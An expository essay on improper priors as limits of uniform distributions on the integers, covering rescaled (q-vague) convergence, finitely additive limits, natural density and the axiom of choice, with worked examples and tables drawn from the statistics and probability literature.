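# Improper Priors as Limits of Uniform Distributions, and Whether the Limits Are Probabilities

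## Uniform distributions on finite sets and why no ordinary one exists on the integers

An improper prior is a set of starting weights, with an infinite total, for a statistical calculation. Probabilities add up to 1, so these weights cannot be probabilities in the ordinary sense. Statisticians still use them routinely, mostly when they want to favour no particular value of an unknown quantity that has no natural upper limit, such as the number of items a factory has made.

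Statisticians know the factory case as the German tank problem. German tanks in the Second World War carried serial numbers, and the Allies used those on captured tanks to estimate how many Germany had built. In the textbook version, the numbers run from 1 to an unknown N. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) presents for teachers the Bayesian solution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of N and lets the analyst use prior knowledge. According to *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022), the German authorities allotted manufacturers blocks of one hundred numbers, and the Allies estimated how far production had run within each block, so no answer could exceed 100. The textbook's N has no upper limit, which makes a uniform prior a problem.

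### Bayes' theorem with a ceiling of six

Suppose first that the factory has made at most six items, and that the analyst knows this but has no reason to prefer one number to another. The principle of insufficient reason, which *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) traces to Laplace, then requires that each value of N from 1 to 6 have probability 1/6. These probabilities are the prior, which the analyst holds before seeing any data.

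Now the analyst picks up two of the items and finds the numbers 2 and 3. If the factory made N items and every pair is equally likely to turn up, this pair has probability 2/(N(N − 1)) when N is at least 3, and probability 0 when N is smaller. The probability of the data under each hypothesis is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data:

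P(N = k | data) = P(data | N = k) · P(N = k) / Σⱼ P(data | N = j) · P(N = j)

The calculation multiplies the prior by the likelihood in each row, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

| N | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/4 |
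| 5 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/60 | 3/20 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/15 | 1/90 | 1/10 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1/9 | 1 |

Only the larger of the two serial numbers affects the result; the pair 1 and 3 would have given the same table. The 1/6 appears in every product and in their sum, so the division cancels it. Bayes' theorem uses only the ratios between the prior weights, so the last column would have been the same if the analyst had given each value of N a weight of 1, or of 100.

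An analyst who knows of no ceiling on N has to make one up, and the choice affects the posterior. With a ceiling of 6, the posterior probability that N = 3 is one half. With a ceiling of 1,000 it is 0.334, and with a ceiling of a million it is 0.333334. The ceiling hardly matters with these data once it is high enough, though with only one serial number it would matter however high the analyst set it. Dropping the ceiling and giving every positive integer the same weight would require a uniform distribution on all of them, if the weights are to be probabilities.

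### The axioms, and a proof in three lines

The standard rules for probability are the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and a probability P assigns a real number to each event so that:

1. no event has a negative probability;
2. the event containing all outcomes has probability 1;
3. if A₁, A₂, A₃, … are events of which no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

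The third axiom is countable additivity. If infinitely many events exclude each other and are countable, meaning that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, then the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity is a weaker rule that applies only to finite lists of events. For example, the probability that N is 3, 4 or 5 is the sum of the three separate probabilities. The two rules are equivalent when there are only finitely many outcomes, because a finite set does not contain infinitely many non-empty events that exclude each other.

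On the positive integers, finite and countable additivity can differ. Suppose each integer k has probability 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities add up to 1, and countable additivity gives the even numbers probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Finite additivity leads to the same value because the total is 1. But finite additivity also allows the probabilities of the single integers to add up to less than 1, which countable additivity forbids. Shalizi (2009), in *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful*, points out that these probabilities then no longer determine the probability of a set such as the even numbers.

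The distribution with weights 1/2ᵏ is an ordinary probability on all the positive integers, but it is far from uniform. No ordinary probability is uniform there:

- Suppose that P satisfies the axioms and that every positive integer has the same probability c.
- By the second and third axioms, 1 = c + c + c + …
- If c = 0 the sum is 0, and if c is positive the sum is infinite; neither is 1.

The two halves of the last line rest on different assumptions. Finite additivity is enough to rule out a positive c, provided that probabilities are real numbers. If c were one in a million, for example, the first million and one integers would together have a probability above 1. The same argument works for any positive real number, because enough copies of it add up to more than 1. Infinitesimals lack this property, so some philosophers have turned to number systems that contain them. Ruling out c =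 0 requires countable additivity, which the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti chose to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes how he considered a fair lottery with one ticket for each positive integer, gave every ticket probability 0 and the whole set probability 1, and kept only finite additivity.

Countable additivity also means that every ordinary distribution on the positive integers puts nearly all its probability below some finite number. If infinitely many probabilities add up to 1, finitely many of them must add up to at least 0.99, or any other figure short of 1. Under the weights 1/2ᵏ, for example, the first ten integers have a total probability of 1,023/1,024. An analyst can spread a prior very widely but has to decide how widely, which is a problem for anyone who wants a prior that expresses no opinion. Shalizi accepts this and regards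 the search for a single probability distribution that represents ignorance as a failure. The problem matters little to subjective Bayesians, for whom a prior states somebody's actual opinion, because, as Kass and Wasserman observe, they have no pressing need for a way to express ignorance.

### Uniform distributions on growing sets

Others approach the missing distribution through a sequence of uniform distributions on finite sets. For each n, let Pₙ be the uniform distribution on {1, …, n}, which gives probability 1/n to every integer up to n and probability 0 to every larger one. Each Pₙ satisfies all three axioms. As n grows, the probability of a fixed set shrinks to 0. For example, {1, …, 10} has probability 10/n once n is at least 10.

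| n | Each integer up to n | {1, …, 10} | All integers above 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 1 |

The probability of any finite set, like that of the first ten integers, goes to zero as n grows, because a set with m members has probability at most m/n under Pₙ. Even the first billion integers have a probability of only one in a million when n = 10¹⁵. Since the total stays at exactly 1, the probability moves outward past every fixed point as n grows.

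For this reason the sequence has no limit in the usual sense. When distributions on the integers converge to an ordinary distribution, the probability of each integer converges to its probability under the limit. Here each of those probabilities goes to 0, so a limiting distribution would have to give 0 to every integer. By countable additivity its total probability would then be 0, although every distribution in the sequence has a total of 1. The same contradiction rules out the case c = 0 in the proof.

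### How flat priors entered statistics

Since the total of the weights cancels in Bayes' theorem, one can try to do without a limiting distribution and give every positive integer the weight 1. The weight of a set is then the number of its members, so {1, …, 10} has weight 10 and the set of even numbers has infinite weight. This assignment is a measure, meaning that it is never negative and is countably additive, but it breaks the second axiom because its total is not 1. A measure used as a prior although its total is infinite is an improper prior, and the one with equal weights is the flat prior. A proper prior is an ordinary probability distribution, with a total of 1. Each distribution Pₙ is a truncated version of the flat prior, restricted to {1, …, n} and divided by n.

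Flat priors were in use long before people worried about whether their total probability was finite. In the essay that introduced Bayes's theorem, published in 1763, Thomas Bayes took all values of an unknown chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a proper prior because the range is bounded. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes Pierre-Simon Laplace's memoir as the first widely read account of "inverse probability", or reasoning from data back to their causes. The memoir dealt with unknown chances and also with unknown locations, such as the true time of an event that several observations put at slightly different moments. A location can lie anywhere on an unbounded line, and a constant density over the whole line has infinite area. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, describe Laplace's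 method as using a constant prior for every unknown, on a scale where its values seemed equally likely, and write that it was arguably the dominant form of statistical inference until the 1920s.

A prior can also be improper on a bounded range. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed that the prior density of an unknown chance p should be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which rises so steeply towards 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. This prior is still named after Haldane, although Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, found that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had derived it eight months earlier.

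Jeffreys did more than anyone else to make improper priors respectable, chiefly through *Theory of Probability* (1939). The book recommends a constant density for a quantity that can take any real value, and a density proportional to 1/σ for a quantity σ that must be positive. It also includes a problem similar to the factory example, in which a traveller arrives in a town of unknown size, sees a tramcar numbered 100, and wants to estimate how many tramcars the town has. Jeffreys gave n tramcars a prior weight proportional to 1/n, which is also improper because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The posterior is then proportional to 1/n² from 100 upwards, and the odds are about even that the town has more than 200 tramcars.

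Jeffreys did not see the infinite totals as a fundamental difficulty. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) reconstructs his argument that the number 1 for certainty is only a convention, so one may use ∞ instead when the range of values is infinite. The paper rejects this argument. If the measure were a probability with ∞ in place of 1, every finite range of values would have prior probability zero, which is an odd claim to make about a quantity one claims to know nothing about. Jeffreys answered that a probability of zero does not imply impossibility. That is true, but it does not explain how Bayes' theorem, a statement about probabilities with a total of 1, can apply.

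Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, note that improper priors remain central to objective Bayesian inference, which tries to let conclusions depend only on the statistical model and the data. Yet Berger and colleagues, who recommend such priors, say that Bayes' theorem no longer applies to them. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2007), in *Bayes Theorem for Improper Priors*, complain that many standard textbooks calculate with improper priors but leave them out of the theory meant to justify those calculations. The usual defence is to call the improper prior a limit of proper ones. For the flat prior on the integers, the proper ones are the distributions Pₙ.

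That defence needs a different notion of limit, because the sequence has no limit in the ordinary sense. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019), in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, compare the two main candidates. One drops only the requirement that the total be 1, and the other drops only countable additivity, so the limit of the uniform distributions depends on which axiom is given up. Whether that limit is still a probability is a separate question. Taraldsen and Lindqvist would amend Kolmogorov's axioms to admit infinite totals, while Senn (2010), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, calls improper priors "probabilities" only in quotation marks.

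## The limit as an infinite measure

Once rescaled, the uniform distributions Pₙ converge to the flat prior in a sense that is weaker than the usual one because it ignores any probability that moves off to infinity.

Both kinds of convergence compare averages. Let f assign a number to every positive integer, and let Pₙ(f) be its average under Pₙ, which is (f(1) + … + f(n))/n. For any other measure Q on the integers, Q(f) is the sum of the values f(k), each multiplied by the weight Q gives k. If f is 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere, Q(f) is the weight of that set.

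### How the total disappears

Narrow convergence, which many textbooks call weak convergence, is the usual kind. Distributions Qₙ converge narrowly to Q if Qₙ(f) approaches Q(f) for every bounded continuous function f. Vague convergence requires this only for continuous functions that are zero outside some compact set. On the integers, every function is continuous and the compact sets are the finite ones, so narrow convergence requires it for all bounded functions, and vague convergence only for functions that are zero outside a finite set.

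The constant function 1 belongs to the first group because it is bounded, but it does not belong to the second. Fleermann and Kirsch (2022), in *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory*, point out that this function forces every narrow limit of probability distributions to have a total of 1. Vague limits can have a smaller total. The table gives the averages of four functions under Pₙ and, in the last column, their values under the zero measure, which assigns every set weight 0.

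| Function f | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Zero measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) = 5, f(2) = 3, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.000008 | 0 |
| f(k) = 1/k | 0.293 | 0.0075 | 0.000014 | 0 |
| 1 on even numbers, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vague convergence is defined using functions like the one in the first row. If f is zero beyond m and never larger than M in size, then Pₙ(f) is at most mM/n in size, which goes to 0. The uniform distributions therefore converge vaguely to the zero measure. The function 1/k is never zero, but it shrinks towards 0 far out, and Fleermann and Kirsch prove that the vague limit of a sequence of probability distributions also gives the right limit for such functions. The zero measure gives the wrong limits for the functions in the last two rows. This rules out a narrow limit, because a narrow limit is also a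 vague limit and would have to be the zero measure.

A sequence of probability distributions can also lose part of its total in the limit. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) gives the example of a distribution that puts probability ½ on the number 1 and ½ on the number N. As N grows, the vague limit is only the weight of ½ on the number 1. Fleermann and Kirsch show that any total from 0 to 1 can occur. To reach a measure with a total of 0.7, one adds a weight of 0.3 at the point n and lets n grow. The lecture notes also prove that every sequence of probability distributions on the real line has a subsequence that converges vaguely, although the limit may be the zero measure.

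Tightness prevents the loss. A sequence of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, there is a single compact set outside which every distribution in the sequence has probability at most ε. The uniform distributions fail this condition even for ε = ½, because the probability of any finite set goes to 0 as n grows. Herdegen, Liang and Shelley (2022) show in *Vague and weak convergence of signed measures* that a vaguely convergent sequence that is tight also converges narrowly, and that on spaces such as the integers and the real line every narrowly convergent sequence is tight.

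Adding an extra point, ∞, to the integers restores the total. The uniform distributions then converge narrowly to a distribution with all its probability at ∞. This correctly describes where the probability went, but it doesn't help the analyst in the factory, who would have to start out certain that the factory had made infinitely many items.

### Changing the scale

The zero measure also fails as a prior, because it gives every hypothesis weight 0 and Bayes' theorem then requires dividing 0 by 0. But Pₙ gives the integers up to n equal weights, which stay equal as their common size, 1/n, goes to 0. Multiplying Pₙ by n gives each integer up to n weight 1 and each larger integer weight 0. If a function f is zero beyond m, then nPₙ(f) = f(1) + … + f(m) whenever n ≥ m. The measures nPₙ therefore converge vaguely to counting measure, which gives every positive integer weight 1 and, used as a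 prior, is the flat prior.

Bioche and Druilhet (2016), in *Approximation of improper priors*, turned this manoeuvre into a general definition. A sequence of measures Πₙ has the rescaled limit Π if there are positive numbers aₙ such that aₙΠₙ converges vaguely to Π. They call this q-vague convergence. The q stands for "quotient", because they treat all positive multiples of a measure as a single object. They do so because constant factors cancel in Bayes' theorem, so each prior in a sequence may be multiplied by its own constant.

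The definition excludes the zero measure as a limit. Otherwise one could choose factors so small that any sequence of probability distributions converged to zero. With that exclusion, Bioche and Druilhet prove that a sequence has at most one rescaled limit, apart from a constant factor. On the integers the argument is short:

- Suppose that aₙΠₙ converges vaguely to Π and bₙΠₙ converges vaguely to Π′.
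- Choose a finite set F large enough to have positive weight under both Π and Π′.
- For any integer k, the ratio Πₙ(k)/Πₙ(F) does not change when Πₙ is replaced by a multiple of itself. It must therefore approach both Π(k)/Π(F) and Π′(k)/Π′(F).
- These two numbers are equal for every k, so Π′ is Π multiplied by the constant Π′(F)/Π(F).

If probability distributions Πₙ, rescaled by factors aₙ, converge to a measure with infinite total mass, then aₙ must tend to infinity. This is because aₙΠₙ has total mass aₙ, which must eventually exceed any bound, since the limit gives arbitrarily large mass to some finite sets. The probability of any fixed finite set therefore tends to 0, because it equals the set's rescaled mass, which converges to a finite value, divided by aₙ. Proper priors can thus approach an improper one only if they converge vaguely to the zero measure before rescaling.

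A sequence with a narrow limit has the same rescaled limit, since every scaling factor can be set to 1. The converse can fail even when the rescaled limit is a probability distribution. For example, the distributions that put probability ½ on the number 1 and ½ on the number N have no narrow limit as N grows, but their rescaled limit is a point mass at 1. This limit doesn't show that half the probability was lost, because measures that differ only by a constant factor count as the same. The same thing happens with a prior that mixes a point mass with an ever wider distribution, which matters for hypothesis tests.

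### Uniform, geometric and Poisson distributions

For priors on the integers, Bioche and Druilhet show that the sequence Πₙ has the rescaled limit Π exactly when there are factors aₙ such that aₙΠₙ(k) approaches Π(k) for every integer k.

The same check works not only for the intervals {1, …, n} but for any finite sets K₁, K₂, K₃, … that are each contained in the next and between them include every positive integer. Multiplying the uniform distribution on Kₙ by the number of members of Kₙ gives every member weight 1. Each integer belongs to all the sets from some stage on, so its weight settles at 1, and the limit is counting measure again. As Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié note, the flat prior is therefore the rescaled limit of uniform distributions on any such sets. If the sets between them included exactly the even numbers, the limit would be counting measure on the even numbers.

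The approximating distributions need not be uniform either. A geometric distribution gives the positive integer k the probability w(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1. It can describe the number of attempts up to the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability w. Dividing by w leaves the weight (1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 1 for every fixed k as w goes to 0. When w is one in a million, the integer 1,000 has 99.9 per cent of the weight of the integer 1.

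However small w is, a geometric distribution is not close to uniform over the range where most of its probability lies. Its mean is 1/w, and an integer near the mean has only about 37 per cent of the weight of the integer 1. The uniform and geometric distributions have the same rescaled limit because the limit compares weights only within a fixed range of integers, and both families become flat over any such range.

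A sequence of distributions can flatten, in the sense that its largest single probability goes to 0, without having a rescaled limit. *Taking rational numbers at random* (Cufaro Petroni, 2019) compares uniform, geometric and Poisson distributions as three ways of making integers more and more nearly equiprobable. The largest single probability goes to 0 in all three cases, but the Poisson distributions have no rescaled limit. The paper uses the integers as denominators of random fractions between 0 and 1, and all three families work for that purpose because the probability that the fraction falls in an interval approaches the interval's length.

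A Poisson distribution with mean n gives the integer k, now allowed to be 0, the probability e⁻ⁿnᵏ/k!. For fixed k this goes to 0 as n grows, so no probability remains in the limit, as with the uniform distributions. But unlike in the uniform case, the ratio of the probability of k + 1 to that of k is n/(k + 1), which grows without bound as n grows. The next table compares the weights of the integers 2 and 1.

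| Weight of 2 divided by weight of 1 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on {1, …, n} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric with w = 1/n | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Poisson with mean n | 5 | 500 | 500,000 |

No choice of factors can fix this. If the factors keep the weight of 5 at 1, the weight of 6 is n/6, which goes to infinity, and the weight of 4 is 5/n, which goes to 0. More generally, a rescaled limit cannot be the zero measure, so it would have to give some integer j a positive weight. Then j + 1 would need an infinite weight, but a rescaled limit gives every finite set a finite weight.

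The Poisson distributions become flat near their mean n, where the ratio n/(k + 1) is close to 1, but the mean grows without bound. Any fixed range of integers therefore ends up far below the mean, where the distribution is not flat. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié observe that if one shifts each distribution back by n, so that its centre stays at 0, the rescaled limit exists and is the flat measure on all the integers. Their most extreme example is a distribution with all its probability at n. It has no rescaled limit because every fixed integer eventually has probability 0, which no rescaling can make positive.

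### The real line and Haldane's prior

On the real line, bounded closed intervals replace finite sets, and length replaces counting. Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, work through the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to M. Its density is 1/M. Multiplying by M gives density 1 on the interval, and as M grows the limit is the constant density on the positive numbers. Normal distributions with mean 0 and variance n, multiplied by √(2πn), have density exp(−θ²/2n) at θ. This tends to 1 at every point as n grows, so the limit is the constant density on the whole line.

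The result can change if the centre of the normal distribution moves too. Bioche and Druilhet take the mean to be n and let the variance vary with n. If the variance grows faster than the mean, the limit is still flat. If the mean grows faster than the variance, there is no rescaled limit. If the mean divided by the variance approaches a positive constant c, the limit has density exp(cθ). A normal prior with mean n and variance n therefore approaches a prior whose density grows by a factor of about 2.7 with every unit of θ. A Poisson distribution with mean n also has variance n and closely resembles that normal distribution near its mean, but it has no rescaled limit. The two distributions differ far from the mean, and as n grows, any fixed range of values ends up far from the mean.

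So a large variance does not guarantee a flat limit, and a limit can be improper without one. Gamma distributions, a standard family of priors for positive quantities, have densities proportional to θᵃ⁻¹exp(−bθ). When a and b both go to 0, the rescaled limit is 1/θ, the density that Jeffreys recommended for a positive quantity. With a = b = 1/n, the mean stays at 1 and the variance is n. Bioche and Druilhet show that the limit is also 1/θ with a = 1/n and b = 1/n^(1/3), although the mean and the variance then both go to 0. In that case the probability concentrates near 0, which is not a possible value, so the probability of every closed interval of positive numbers still goes to 0.

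Haldane's prior for an unknown chance p arises in a similar way. The beta distribution with both parameters equal to a has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹. As a goes to 0, this expression rises to Haldane's density, 1/(p(1 − p)), while nearly all the probability moves toward 0 and 1. When a is 0.001, the interval from 0.01 to 0.99 has a probability of only about 0.005.

The limit depends on whether 0 and 1 count as possible values of p. If they do not, compact sets stop short of both ends, and the rescaled limit is Haldane's prior. If they do, the whole range from 0 to 1 is compact, so no probability can escape, and the beta distributions converge narrowly to an ordinary distribution with probability ½ at p = 0 and ½ at p = 1. Haldane's prior cannot be the limit in this case, because it gives a compact set infinite weight. Including the end points therefore changes the limit, even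 though every beta distribution in the sequence gives them probability 0.

The two limits also contain different information. Suppose the parameters a and b both go to 0, with a always three times b. If the end points are included, the limit puts probability ¾ at 1 and ¼ at 0. If they are excluded, the limit is Haldane's prior, as it was for equal parameters. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié conclude that the rescaled limit describes a sequence inside its domain but not how the probability divides between the edges.

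None of this depends on the scale used to measure p. Bioche and Druilhet prove that rescaled limits carry over to any new parameter that is a continuous function of the old one with a continuous inverse. One such parameter is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which goes from −∞ to +∞ as p goes from 0 to 1. Haldane's density is constant in the log-odds, so his prior on p is equivalent to the flat prior on the real line.

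### Ratios without a total

Rescaling preserves the ratio between the weights of any two finite sets, provided that the second has positive weight in the limit. When n is at least 12, the set {1, 2, 3} is a quarter as probable as {1, …, 12} under Pₙ, and it also has a quarter of the weight under counting measure. Such ratios can be used to define conditional probabilities.

The limit need not preserve the total. Each Pₙ has total 1, while their rescaled limit has an infinite total. The opposite can happen too. Give each positive integer k the weight 1/2ᵏ + 1/n. For every n these weights add up to infinity, yet as n grows they converge to the weights 1/2ᵏ, which add up to 1. Bioche and Druilhet prove a general result: every improper prior is a rescaled limit of probability distributions, and every probability distribution is a rescaled limit of improper priors. They take the first half as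 a reason to admit improper priors into the theory, much as one admits irrational numbers as limits of fractions. The first half also weakens the usual defence of the flat prior, because being a limit of proper priors does not favour it over its rivals. A prior that gives the integer k the weight 2ᵏ is also such a limit.

Counting measure also gives no probability for the event that N is even. The even numbers have infinite weight, as do all the integers together, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The same is true of the multiples of a thousand. The probability of an even number approaches ½ under the original uniform distributions, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié give an example in which it approaches 1 even though the limiting measure is the same. Let the n-th set consist essentially of the first n² even numbers and the first n odd numbers. These sets also grow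 to include every positive integer, so the uniform distributions on them have counting measure as their rescaled limit. The probability of an even number under them is n²/(n² + n), which is already above 0.999 when n is 1,000 and approaches 1. Counting measure alone therefore cannot determine whether the probability should be ½ or 1. A finitely additive limit does give the even numbers a probability, but its value depends on the sequence of finite sets used.

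## The limit as a finitely additive probability

Under the uniform distributions Pₙ, the probability of an even number approaches ½ while the probability of each single integer approaches 0. A limit can have both of these values and still have a total probability of 1 if it is finitely but not countably additive. Every finite set then has probability 0, but infinite sets can have any probability from 0 to 1.

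### Natural density

The natural density of a set A of positive integers is the limit of Pₙ(A), the share of the first n integers that belong to A, where that limit exists:

d(A) = lim |A ∩ {1, …, n}| / n

The multiples of m have density 1/m, because their number up to n differs from n/m by less than one. Finite sets have density 0, and so do some infinite sets, such as the perfect squares, whose share of the integers up to n is about 1/√n. The primes also have density 0, but they thin out more slowly. Wenmackers (2024), in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ*, notes that their share falls like 1/ln n. They make up 7.8 per cent of the first million integers and 5.1 per cent of the first billion.

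If two disjoint sets have densities, the density of their union is the sum of their densities, so density is finitely additive. It is not countably additive, because each integer has density 0 but the set of all integers has density 1.

Some sets have no density. One is the set of integers whose first digit is 1.

| Integers up to | Number that begin with 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 111 | 0.111 |
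| 1,999 | 1,111 | 0.556 |
| 9,999 | 1,111 | 0.111 |
| 19,999 | 11,111 | 0.556 |

The share keeps swinging between 1/9 and 5/9 because each new run of such integers is about as long as everything before it. Wenmackers constructs a set with wider swings, made up of the integers 3 and 4, 17 to 256, 65,537 to about 4.3 billion, and so on. Each run, and each gap, is so much longer than everything before it that the share comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

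These sets are rare in the sense that if one tosses a fair coin for every integer and collects the integers that get heads, the resulting set has density ½ with probability 1. But combining two sets that have a density can produce one that doesn't. Let B contain the even numbers among the integers with an odd number of binary digits, and the odd numbers among those with an even number of binary digits. The integers 2k and 2k + 1 have equally many binary digits, so B contains exactly one of them, and its density is ½. The even numbers also have density ½. The even numbers in B are those with an odd number of binary digits, and their share of the integers up to N keeps oscillating between about 1/6 and 1/3 as N grows, so they have no density.

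So an analyst can have a probability for "N is even" and another for "N is in B" but none for "N is even and in B". Leaving out the sets without a density doesn't solve this. *Range of density measures* (Sleziak and Ziman, 2013) points out that any collection that contains all the sets with a density, and the unions, intersections and complements of its members, contains every set of integers. An analyst who wants the usual operations on events therefore has to assign a probability to every set of integers.

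### Extending density to every set

The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about infinite-dimensional spaces, supplies the missing probabilities. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié describe how it applies to a sequence of distributions. For the uniform distributions, the construction works with bounded functions f on the integers and their averages Pₙ(f):

1. If the averages Pₙ(f) converge, let P(f) be their limit. This covers the constant function 1, and also the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere whenever A has a density.
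2. For every bounded f, let p(f) be the upper limit of the averages, which is the largest number that they approach again and again. Where P is already defined, it equals p.
3. Take a function g that has no value yet and choose one. Since P has to be linear, this also fixes its value for every sum of g, or a multiple of g, and a function dealt with earlier. The theorem guarantees that at least one choice keeps P from exceeding p anywhere.
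4. Continue until every bounded function has a value.

The probability of a set A is the value of P for the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The whole space has probability 1 by the first step, and finite additivity follows from linearity. No probability is negative, because P never exceeds p. If f is never negative, the averages of −f are never positive, so P(−f) is at most 0 and P(f) is at least 0. Applying the same bound to the function for A and to its negative shows that the probability of A lies between the lower and upper limits of its probabilities under Pₙ. A finitely additive probability with this property for every set is a finitely additive limit of the sequence.

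The construction works for any sequence of distributions on the integers. The Poisson distributions with mean n, for example, have finitely additive limits although they have no rescaled limit.

Finitely additive limits need not be unique. If the first function added in step 3 is the indicator of the integers that begin with 1, those integers can get any probability from 1/9 to 5/9, and the sequence gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Each choice restricts the later ones. For example, if the integers that begin with 1 get probability 0.3, those that begin with another digit must get 0.7.

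Step 4 uses the axiom of choice. We must choose a value for each of uncountably many functions, and no rule tells us which value to choose. The axiom asserts that infinitely many choices can be made together without a rule. Wenmackers notes that a weaker principle is enough here, but some such principle is needed. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, proved that the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice do not imply that there is a finitely additive probability on all sets of integers that gives each integer probability 0. This remains true if we add the axiom of dependent choice, which allows a sequence of choices made one after another and which constructivists generally accept.

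Lauwers's proof uses such a probability P to construct an object already known to require the axiom of choice. He takes an infinite set A with members n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < … and forms the set A₀ of all integers from n₀ up to but not including n₁, from n₂ up to but not including n₃, and so on. Deleting n₀ from A and repeating the construction gives the complement of A₀, except for finitely many integers, which have probability 0. So if A₀ has probability above ½, the new set has probability below ½, and vice versa. Lauwers handles a probability of exactly ½ separately. He then sorts the infinite sets A into two classes according to whether the probability of A₀ exceeds ½. Every infinite set has an infinite subset in the other class, and the set theorist Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that the weaker axioms do not imply that such a sorting exists.

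Lauwers was responding to *Using Finitely Additive Probability* (Kadane and O'Hagan, 1995), which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for extending a partial assignment of probabilities to all sets. Kadane and O'Hagan had imagined a computer scientist who asks for the probability that a random integer has some property. Lauwers concluded that their answer is of no use to her, because nobody can construct such a probability and so nobody can write a program for it. That is fair if she wants an answer for every property, but too harsh if she wants to know about even numbers or primes, since density answers those questions without any arbitrary choice.

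A partial remedy is to define the probability on only some sets of integers. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, propose a condition, weak thinnability, that is stricter than agreement with density. This condition determines a unique probability for every set in a collection that includes some sets without a density. The collection contains the complement of each member and the union of any two disjoint members.

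### Three meanings of "uniform"

A distribution on a finite set is uniform if every member has the same probability. On the integers, many very different distributions meet this condition. Consider the distributions that put all their probability on the single integer n. As n grows, these have no rescaled limit, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that their finitely additive limits are all the finitely additive probabilities that give every integer probability 0. Some of these limits give every set a probability of either 0 or 1, so they give probability 1 to either the even or the odd numbers. We would not normally call this a fair draw, even though every integer has the same probability.

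Kadane and O'Hagan therefore considered two stronger conditions, and Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, added a third:

- **Agreement with density:** every set that has a density has that density as its probability.
- **Shift invariance:** adding 1 to every member of a set leaves its probability unchanged.
- **Equal residue classes:** for every m, the integers that leave a given remainder on division by m have probability 1/m.

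Schirokauer and Kadane prove that agreement with density implies shift invariance, that shift invariance implies equal probabilities for the residue classes of each modulus, and that neither implication holds in reverse. For example, the three residue classes modulo 3 are shifts of one another, apart from a single integer, so shift invariance gives each of them probability ⅓. The first implication is harder to prove because it also covers sets without a density. One can split such a set into its odd and even members, so that neither part contains two neighbouring integers. Adding suitable odd numbers to either part gives a set of density ½, which still has density ½ if one shifts the part but not the added numbers. The part therefore has the same probability before and after the shift.

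A shift-invariant probability need not agree with density. For example, the runs from n² to n² + n − 1 (1, then 4 and 5, then 9 to 11, and so on) together form a set with density ½, because each run covers about half the distance to the next square. The uniform distribution on the n-th run gives this set probability 1, and shifting any set by 1 changes its probability by at most 1/n. The finitely additive limits as n grows are therefore shift-invariant, and they also give the set probability 1. Schirokauer and Kadane use the same set and prove that shift-invariant probabilities can give it any value from 0 to 1.

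Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that the finitely additive limits of Poisson distributions, as the mean goes to infinity, are all shift-invariant, but that some give a set a probability different from its density. A Poisson distribution with mean 4ᵏ has a standard deviation of 2ᵏ. The integers within k standard deviations of 4ᵏ, taken together for all k, form a set of density 0, but the Poisson distribution with mean 4ᵏ gives this set a probability that approaches 1 as k grows.

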